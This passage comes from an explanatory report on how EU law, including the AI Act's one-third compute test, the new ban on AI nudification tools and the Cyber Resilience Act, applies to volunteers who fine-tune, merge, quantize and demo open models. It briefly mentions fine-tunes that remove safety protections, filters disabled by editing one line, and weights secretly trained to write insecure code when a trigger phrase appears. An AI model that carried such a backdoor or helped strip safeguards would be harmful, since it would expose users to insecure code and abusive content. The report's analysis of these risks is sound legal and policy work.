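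Outside these laws, the sponsor is responsible for its own carelessness. If it pressed Ben to publish before he had tested the merge, the injured user could sue it for negligence under national law. Ben could also ask the sponsor to promise in writing to pay his legal costs, but this would help him only if the sponsor could afford to pay, and the user could still sue him.

### Vague wording and the cost of volunteering

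Critics object that the line is too vague for people without lawyers, and that it punishes volunteers for covering their costs. Recital 15 gives them grounds, since on a literal reading a student who rents computers for 200 euros and receives 201 euros in donations has met one of the signs of commercial activity. *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents to a 2025 survey of the open-source world had little or no familiarity with the Act.

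The Commission says that covering costs does not make sharing commercial, that costs include a reasonable living, and that even a surplus matters little if everyone gets the same software. Lewis Silkin, a third law firm, also reads the final guidance as treating voluntary donations as non-commercial. This deals with the student's problem and most of the unfairness, because a volunteer can control who gets access to a model far more easily than how much strangers donate.

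Authorities still have to decide what counts as a perk, a fair wage or a plan to profit, and those in different member states may disagree. Volunteers have no comparable guidance on donations under the Product Liability Directive, which is a larger gap because a mistake could mean paying for someone's injury. The guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act gives Ana a good argument in such a case, but it does not guarantee that she would win.

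Volunteers who are plainly outside the Act can still take on duties through contracts. *Contributing to the European Commission’s upcoming CRA guidance* (2026), which the French consultancy Inno³ prepared with the open-source business association CNLL in response to the draft, warns of a "contractual cascade", in which companies that must vouch for their products pass demands on to the community projects inside them. A company that uses Ben's merge might ask him for security documents or a promise to fix security holes within days. He is free to refuse, and because he gives the merge away, the company has little to bargain with except money. If he accepts payment for optional support, he can stay outside the Act, but he will owe the company whatever the contract promises.

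## Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

Ana needs the AI Act's open-source exemption only if she counts as a provider under the Act. The Act puts most of its duties on providers, and it regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained weights plus the design needed to run them. Under recital 97, it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a chat window. The lab's weights are a model, as are the files that Ana, Ben and Chloe posted, and the Hub's demo is a system.

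The boundary between a model and a system is not always clear. Ben's script starts his model on the downloader's machine, and if it also opened a chat window, he would arguably be distributing a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that gaps in the Act's definitions make it uncertain who owes a provider's duties when a product has many parts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that model duties and system duties are independent. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model owes both, while a company that builds one on somebody else's model normally owes only the system duties.

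The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply that definition, but they are not binding. If a developer uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider, even if they are outside the EU. The hosting company does not become a provider by storing the file. When a group of volunteers builds a model together, the provider is usually the group's coordinator.

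These duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A training run of 10^23 FLOP is roughly what a language model with a billion parameters needs when trained on a large amount of data. The lab's model took 10^24 FLOP, so it is presumed to be general-purpose. The presumption can fail in unusual cases. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

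A hobbyist with no business behind them could also argue that their upload never reached the market, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include a first upload to a public hub, with no exception for hobbyists, but its guidelines also refer to the Blue Guide and its business-related standard. The argument is reasonable, but it is risky to rely on until a court or the Commission accepts it.

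### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when a person who changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

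It is hard to tell whether a change to a model is significant, so the Commission adopted an indicator that is easier to check. It regards a modifier as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This test doesn't apply to the original developer. If the developer fine-tunes or quantizes its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date.

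Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk.

The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the true one. Suppose a fine-tuner uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a lab's model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. The true threshold is a third of 10^24, about 3.3 × 10^23, so the fine-tuner is well below it. If the lab had kept its figure secret and the fine-tuner could not estimate it, the same work would exceed the substitute threshold and make the fine-tuner a provider.

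The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed to train a model grows with its size. A fixed threshold would have caught people who modify large models more often than people who make the same change to small ones. For many language models, the guidelines give a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out in a comparison of the two runs. In effect, the test is whether the fine-tuner trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. By this formula, the lab's 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 21 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 7 trillion.

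### The sum for Ana, Ben and Chloe

For Ana's 50 million training tokens and 8 billion parameters, the formula gives:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The threshold is about 140,000 times higher. Even the substitute threshold for an unknown base model would be about 14,000 times higher. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but no plausible estimation error could change the result here.

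One of the Commission's sample calculations uses an Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, running at half its peak speed. At that rate, Ana's training takes about 80 minutes on one processor, while reaching the threshold for becoming a provider would take about 187,000 hours. If an hour costs two euros, her run would cost under three euros and reaching the threshold would cost about 375,000 euros.

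Ben is even further below the threshold. Each weight in his merge took two multiplications and an addition, so the whole model took about 2.4 × 10^10 operations, none of which was training in the usual sense. He also tested different mixtures on his sponsor's computers, but the Commission excludes pure evaluation from even its broadest measure of training compute. If an authority counted it anyway, running 1,000 mixtures on a million tokens each would come to about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/20,000 of the threshold.

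When the European Commission decides whether a merged model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it counts the compute used to train all the weights combined in it. If someone merged two separately trained models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result would total 1.2 × 10^25 and be presumed to pose systemic risk, although neither parent was. The Commission does not explain who would then be its provider. If the second parent's whole training counted as part of the modification, the person who merged the models would count as the provider under the one-third test without having trained anything. That reading seems strained for ordinary models, because the Commission uses the broader count only for systemic risk. The question also matters little to Ben, because models that merge well usually descend from one base, whose training should count only once.

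Chloe's quantization takes a few operations per weight and usually no training. The lab therefore remains the only provider of a model in the chain. The European Commission intends this outcome and says in its published FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It expects more people to become providers as they use more compute to modify models. For now, the most likely are probably companies that continue a model's basic training on a huge new collection of text, for example to teach it another language.

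### The duties of a modifier who crosses the line

If a company trains the lab's model on another 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, it crosses the line and becomes a provider. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how Hugging Face repositories have responded to the law, the provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative.

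A modifier has these duties only for its modification. The company would document its own changes, apply its copyright policy to the training text it added and summarise that text. It would not have to document how the lab trained the original model.

The modifier's obligations are much stricter if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified version is then presumed to have it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

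The open-source exemption frees providers of models without systemic risk from preparing technical documentation for authorities, giving information to developers who build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since an open licence reveals little about what a model was trained on.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must not monetise the model, and the tests described above for donations and paid access apply. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. The Commission accepts reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The provider must also publish the weights and explain the model's architecture, capabilities,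 limitations and use. A provider who uploaded the weights without a model card would probably lose the exemption.

Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and now also covers systems that make sexual deepfakes. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The law firm William Fry confirms in its summary of the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50 that open-source systems remain fully subject to it. Releasing a demo's code under an open licence therefore does not exempt the developer from either article.

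### Compute or behaviour

The simplest objection to the one-third test is that it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than how much the model changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that quantization can alter a model's behaviour, but the compute it uses doesn't show by how much. For fine-tuning, the link between compute and behaviour depends on the method and on whether the change adds or removes a skill, because adding one is much harder. For example, a fine-tune that removes safety protections with little compute can change which requests a model will answer more than a fine-tune that uses far more.

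Some lawyers would therefore sort changes by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) classes a minor fine-tune or new standing instructions as insubstantial, and jailbreaking, which means defeating a model's safeguards, as substantial. Under this approach, a volunteer who deliberately trained a model to stop refusing requests would become its provider, even if the training took only an hour.

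The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, published the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues in October 2025, but the findings are the researchers' own. They propose comparing the two models' behaviour directly and describe two ways to do it.

The first way is to compare the models' capability profiles. Testers give the original and modified models tasks of graded difficulty in four areas of ability and record the level each model reaches. They then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If the original scored 3.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0 and the modified model scored 3.0, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.8, the distance would be 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the distance exceeded some limit, the modified model would count as a new model.

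The second way compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If both models get 80 out of 100 four-option questions right, they would both be right by chance on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 90 questions, the similarity is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Identical models that were certain of every answer would score 1, and unrelated models would score 0.

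The researchers prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are by definition good at many things, and a profile captures broad changes. But the jump in dangerous doses after Ben's merge would barely affect a broad profile, so this choice would not help the person who took the overdose. Comparing individual answers could reveal the change, but only if someone had included questions about medicine doses. A capability profile also shows only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of such tendencies but leave it for later work.

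A long chain of modifications can also take a model past the limit even if no single step exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and Ana moves the model by 0.1, Ben by 0.3 and Chloe by 0.3, all in the same direction. Chloe's version is then 0.7 away from the lab's. Regulators would have to decide whether she is responsible for the whole distance or only for her own step. The study sets no limit because the researchers regard that as a policy choice.

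There is a strong practical case for a fixed compute threshold, because Ana can check whether she will cross it before she starts, using numbers she already has. She could apply a behavioural test only after paying for the training. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a European Commission spokesperson considered the compute criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to check. However, the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and leaves room to change its approach.

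The one-third test is simple, but it relies on modifiers to calculate their compute honestly, and they need not show the calculation to anyone unless the authorities ask. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no regulator has an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute. This criticism is aimed at the 10^25 threshold, but it also applies to the one-third test.

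Whether the threshold is in the right place depends on the duties it triggers. The provider of an ordinary open-source model owes a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If a behavioural test made Ben and Chloe providers, they would have to summarise data they never used, and neither would have to check any medicine doses. A test based on compute is a fair match for duties that are mostly about data, because a modification large enough to exceed the threshold will probably have used a lot of data.

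The case for a behavioural test is much stronger for models with systemic risk, whose providers must test for dangers and reduce them. Someone who removes the safeguards from such a model with little computing power takes on none of those duties. The Commission justifies its threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Yet Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The original provider can test likely modifications, but cannot guarantee how a modified model will behave.

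### Who provides the hosted demo

A demo is a system, so its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and makes it available under their own name. The one-third test does not apply, nor does any other compute threshold. The Act also gives some duties to deployers, who use a system under their own authority for something other than a personal, non-professional purpose. The same person or company can be both provider and deployer.

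In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) conclude that it is "not trivial to decide" who is responsible for demos on Hugging Face. They distinguish Spaces, which users build, from the small test boxes on model pages. Hugging Face supplied the interface for the test boxes and switched it on by default, while the model's owner could adjust the settings. They suggest that Hugging Face could be both provider and deployer in some of these cases, even though it did not control the model.

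The invented example so far leaves open who built the demo that gave the wrong dose. On the Act's definition, the answer probably depends on these facts:

| How the demo came about | Likely provider of the system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe wrote it and published it under her account, and the Hub lent the processors | Chloe | She built the system and offers it under her name |
| Another user built it from Chloe's file | That user | Chloe supplied only a model |
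| The Hub automatically added its own chat box to Chloe's page | The Hub | It built the interface and runs it under its own brand |
| Chloe filled in the Hub's template and chose the settings | Unclear, perhaps both | Each of them made part of the system |

Owning the computers should not determine who the provider is, or every cloud company would be the provider of its customers' chatbots. Who builds the interface and puts their name on it matters more. When the Hub designs the page, decides that it will appear and displays its own logo, Chloe should probably not be the only provider, since she only uploaded a file.

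A demo's author could also become the provider of the model itself. A developer can release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use in the EU, including in other people's systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who then builds that model into a system and offers the system in the EU counts as the model's provider, however little compute they used. The demo's author may never have seen the restriction if someone earlier in the chain dropped the licence terms.

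For an ordinary chatbot demo, the provider's main duties come from Article 50. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image systems in early 2025, before the marking duty applied, and found machine-readable marks in images from 19. On Hugging Face, they found marks from only two of ten tools, and one of those marked only some of its images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models powered many of the tools, had built marking into some of their releases, but it often did not carry over to systems that other people built. The duty therefore falls heavily on small demo authors, although a base developer is often better placed to add a robust mark. The Commission encourages base developers to add one, according to William Fry, but Article 50 requires this only if they also provide a system.

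Telling the visitor that they were talking to AI would probably not have prevented the overdose. The Act has stricter safety rules for high-risk systems, which can include AI in medical devices. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a person whose change makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. If Chloe had presented the demo as a tool for working out medicine doses, she might have taken on a provider's duties. A general chatbot that happens to answer a medical question is much less likely to count as high-risk, though CERRE notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI is hard to determine.

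### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce model providers' duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The higher figure is the maximum, so a volunteer with no turnover faces the same 15-million-euro limit as a small company, though any fine must be proportionate. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

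The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also covers an open letter whose signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. Under the Commission's draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A modifier who crosses the one-third compute threshold should therefore keep records of the calculation for at least ten years.

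The transparency rules in Article 50 also took effect on 2 August 2026. *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The same marking duty now applies to old and new demos that generate images or text. The rules for high-risk systems will take effect later, in December 2027 for some and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

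National authorities will normally supervise a volunteer's demo, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also made the model. Many countries have been slow to prepare. 高 (2026) reports in the Yicai news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The injured user can complain to an authority about the demo, but any compensation would have to come from a civil claim.

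## Derivatives that make sexual images of real people

An adapter that undresses people in photographs takes very little compute to train, so its author will never come near the one-third threshold for becoming a model's provider. The AI Act's ban on such tools instead depends on what a system is for and what it can foreseeably produce. An open licence does not avoid the ban, because the open-source exemption does not cover the practices banned in Article 5.

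The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. By early January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). It quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", which was why lawmakers were going after the technology. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, added the ban to Article 5, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

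### What Article 5 now bans

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, with narrow exceptions such as police work. Both points ban placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

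Point (ba) does not cover every degrading image. It excludes cartoonish pictures and edits that do not change how much of the body is exposed, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), by two policy specialists at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, points out that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and might not be covered.

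A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. An ordinary image generator with no filter can therefore be illegal even if its maker did not intend it to produce nudity. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the ban as extending beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

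The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible". If a model undresses a real person in nine out of ten attempts, the result is clearly reproducible. One success in fifty is harder to classify, because a determined user could still get such an image in a few minutes by repeating the prompt.

Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Someone who makes landscapes with an unfiltered model does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a banned image by accident.

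It is less clear whether Article 5 covers private use. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from users' duties when their activity is purely personal and non-professional (the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the text in a marked-up copy of the Act). This casts doubt on the argument by Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary published on a Swedish digital-rights site, that undressing an identifiable person on a home computer directly breaches Article 5. EU Directive 2024/1385 doesn't cover images kept private, since its offence requires the offender to make the material accessible to the public. A man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph and shows nobody may therefore break no EU rule, though he may well commit a crime under national law.

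The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized businesses (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small firm with a turnover of 1 million euros therefore faces at most 70,000 euros. A volunteer who runs no business has no turnover, so under the wording the limit is 35 million euros, though a hobbyist is unlikely to be fined that much.

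### Whether an adapter is an AI system

Article 5's ban covers AI systems, but a weights file alone is a model, and an adapter is only part of a model. On a literal reading, the ban therefore does not apply to a person who uploads only an adapter.

Commentators have not settled whether the ban covers distributing model weights. Alexandersson writes that this is not obvious, but also that anyone who trains an undressing adapter is the provider of a banned system and may not share it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or were linked to it, for example by a page that advertised an undressing tool beside their portrait. They recommend that the new rules "also cover" the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they doubt the ban already does.

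The case for including adapters draws on recital 12 of the amending law, which mentions open-source releases as one way of distributing a system. Its list of safeguards includes cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse, both of which affect the weights. Excluding adapters would also let the developer of an undressing tool avoid the law by leaving out the prompt window, which free programs supply anyway.

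On the other hand, the lawmakers could have written "model" but wrote "system". An open-source release can be a complete program, so the recital's mention of such releases does not prove that the lawmakers meant bare weights. Courts also tend to read rules with heavy penalties narrowly, and according to recital 15, some penalties under this ban may be criminal in nature.

The literal reading seems stronger for a file on its own. But if the author just adds a script that opens a prompt window, or the hub's page lets visitors run the adapter in their browser, somebody is providing a system. An author who publishes both an adapter and a demo for it gains no legal advantage by keeping them in separate repositories.

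An author who isn't running a business has a further defence, because "placing on the market" requires commercial activity. "Putting into service" does not, but it means supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately. Two hobbyists who exchange an undressing tool for private use may therefore both fall outside Article 5, in which case only criminal law would apply to them.

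The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. They will complement its 2025 guidelines on banned practices. The 2025 guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. The new draft may still change, so relying on it is risky for adapter authors.

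### From the lab to the Hub

The ban does not apply to the text models in the chain from the lab to Chloe, because they don't generate images. Suppose instead that the lab publishes a general image model that it has trained to refuse requests for nude pictures of real people. Ana trains an adapter that makes people in photographs appear nude, Ben merges it into an image model, Chloe offers Ben's merge in a demo, and the Hub stores the files.

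The lab did not intend any of this. Its responsibility depends on whether someone can get the banned images from its model "without requiring significant technical modification". Training Ana's adapter looks like a significant modification, but once she has posted it, others can load it with a line or two of code. A regulator could argue that a public adapter makes the misuse foreseeable and easy.

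That argument would make the lab responsible for files it neither made nor controls. The significant step is the training that changed the model's behaviour, and an easy final download does not change who did that training. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) says that under the new rules, a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, creates a new system and is responsible for it. Article 5 does not state this, but the reading fits its limit on technical modification. It also matches what *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) requested on behalf of the human rights group AlgorithmWatch before the text was final.

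The lab would be in a weaker position if its only safeguard were a separate filter that users can switch off by editing one line of code, which is hardly a significant technical modification. Developers of open-weight image models therefore have good reason to build protection into the weights, by removing sexual images from the training data or training the model to refuse.

Ana clearly has the banned purpose. Her only real defences are that an adapter is not a system and that she acted outside any business. Writing "for consenting adults only" on the model card would not be enough. Under recital 12, the provider of a system meant to make intimate images of real people should distribute it in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proved. That is not possible with a file that strangers download and run at home.

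Ben's position depends on what he knew and what his merge does. If he advertises the undressing function, he shares Ana's purpose. Suppose instead that he adds Ana's adapter at one-third strength to twenty others for lighting, clothing and skin texture, without looking closely at hers. Each affected layer becomes W + BA/3 plus the other adapters' changes. The undressing may then work less often, but if it still works regularly, the result is reproducible, and whether Ben could have foreseen it depends on what Ana's page disclosed. He would struggle to claim surprise if the adapter was called "undress". Like Ana, he can argue that weights are not a system, unless his loading script opens a prompt window.

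Chloe can't use that argument, because a demo is a system and she offers it under her own name. If she built it for undressing people, the ban applies directly. If she presents it as a general photo editor, she needs adequate safeguards, and a warning to users is unlikely to suffice. She can filter prompts, run an image classifier on each result before the visitor sees it, and block people who keep trying. Recital 12 calls for more from providers who keep control of a system, for instance by running it on a web page, than from those who release files. Providers who keep control may also have to follow up on misuse and report it.

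Storing Ana's file does not make the Hub a provider, and a host's duties towards files it only stores come mostly from other laws. But if the Hub automatically attached its own "generate" button to her page, it would be running an undressing tool under its own brand. The problem is real, as seven of the nine leading image tools in the AI Forensics audit would undress a woman on a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

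### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

In March 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating, Seck and Maier were worried about the wording of the safeguards condition. They pointed out that no technical measure can prevent every banned image and that the proposals gave little detail on what would be sufficient, so providers could judge their own filters generously. They wanted the law to make providers explain how their safeguards work and how effective they should be, in enough detail for independent technologists to check.

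Recital 12 of the final law, as reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way to report misuse. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. When someone reports a way around the safeguards, the provider should make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system.

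Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of people, but that users can get around those blocks. A demo author whose filter works about as well as the leading companies' filters has a good argument that it is adequate, even if it misses some images.

The recital does not specify how much reduction is sufficient. If visitors make 10,000 attempts and a filter stops 99% of them, the demo still produces 100 abusive images. Whether that is adequate probably depends on what other filters achieve at the time, so a safeguard that is adequate this year may not be next year. Recitals also do not bind courts. The word "demonstrably" implies that providers should have test results, but it does not require them to publish any.

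A fixed pass rate would be easier to apply, but it would go out of date and would treat a volunteer's demo like a product with millions of users. A flexible standard is workable for Chloe because she can add a better filter right away. The lab cannot update copies of its model that people have already downloaded, so "reasonable" correction can mean little more than improving the next version and asking hubs to remove adapters that defeat its protections. Alexandersson expects some providers to block lawful images to be safe, and some users to move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

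### Enforcement so far

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The European Commission says individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Recital 16 preserves national remedies for violations of a person's image, privacy or dignity. So if someone ran a woman's photograph through Chloe's demo, she can seek damages under her own country's law while an authority pursues the fine.

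Slow national preparations for the AI Act also affect this ban. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Italy and Denmark were among the few countries that had passed the laws their authorities needed to enforce it in mid-2026, while Luxembourg's officials could act under data protection law but not under the AI Act. Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency, which Köver says has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties.

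On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. These are sensible targets because most people find such tools through app stores and search engines, but none of them is a model hub, which leaves oversight of the supply of adapters largely to national authorities.

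### British and American rules on the tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An adapter trained for that purpose fits the description even if it has no prompt window, so it doesn't matter whether the adapter counts as a system. The offence doesn't cover tools that undress adults, but in December 2025 the government announced a separate ban on creating and supplying nudification tools. British offences often take effect in stages, so uploaders need to check the start date of each one.

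In the United States, Texas and California take contrasting approaches. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The prohibition is narrower than the EU ban, because an unfiltered general image model and Ben's merge of twenty adapters both have other uses. The Texas law also applies to "systems", so Ana could repeat her argument there.

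California's Assembly Bill 621, in force since the same date, instead lets victims sue people who knowingly facilitate sexual deepfakes or recklessly aid those who make them. It also targets businesses that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service after receiving notice. A business that has not stopped within 30 days faces a presumption against it. Here, what Ana knew about the use of her adapter matters more than whether the file counts as a system. A reckless host could also face a claim, though federal law may shield it.

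## The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive

Two other EU laws deal with harms that the ban on sexual images doesn't cover, such as an overdose taken on the advice of the Hub's demo, or an attacker taking over someone's computer through the security hole in Ben's loading script. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. Both exclude open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so they probably don't apply to Ana and Ben. They probably do apply to Chloe, because her subscribers pay to get her compressed file first.

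### Whether weights are software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". Under the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), computer code is either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Ben's script is plainly source code. His weights are a long list of numbers that do nothing until a program multiplies them by the user's input, so on this definition they look like data. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, interprets the definition as covering all code that lets someone give a computer orders, which weights alone do not do.

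The answer can depend on the file format. Many older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can include ordinary code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. A malicious pickle file can take over a machine. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels.

Packaging probably matters more. The Commission's draft treats a printer and the drivers on the maker's website as one product, because the printer cannot work without them. By the same reasoning, a script and the weights it loads would form one product, and anyone who sold the bundle would be responsible for the security of both. That could include weights secretly trained to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared. A person who sold the weights alone could reasonably argue that the Act does not apply. Orrick notes that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act,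 but for now the question is open.

The Hub's demo is easier to classify because it runs remotely. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise run on their side, but usually not software that runs remotely. The exception is remote processing that a downloaded product needs. If the Hub offered a phone app that sent each question to a model on its servers, the software on those servers would count as part of the app.

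### What a manufacturer must do

A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. From 11 December 2027 it must assess the security risks, build the product to meet the Act's requirements, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Most manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. They must also check components they take from others, including free ones.

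After the sale, manufacturers must still test the product regularly and fix security holes for at least five years, unless people will stop using it sooner. Compressed models often go out of date within months, so Chloe could probably justify a much shorter support period. Under the draft, she could also stop fixing old versions once her users can move to the newest one for free. Calling every file a "beta" would not spare her these duties for long, because the Act allows unfinished software on the market only for as long as testing takes.

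Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix.

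The reporting clock starts when the manufacturer's first assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform does not yet record that moment for an exploited vulnerability, so a manufacturer has to keep its own evidence of when it knew. Authorities cannot fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under recital 121, when authorities set a fine for someone who is not a business, they should consider the general level of income in the country and the person's economic situation. These provisions would reduce the consequences for Chloe but would not remove her duty to report.

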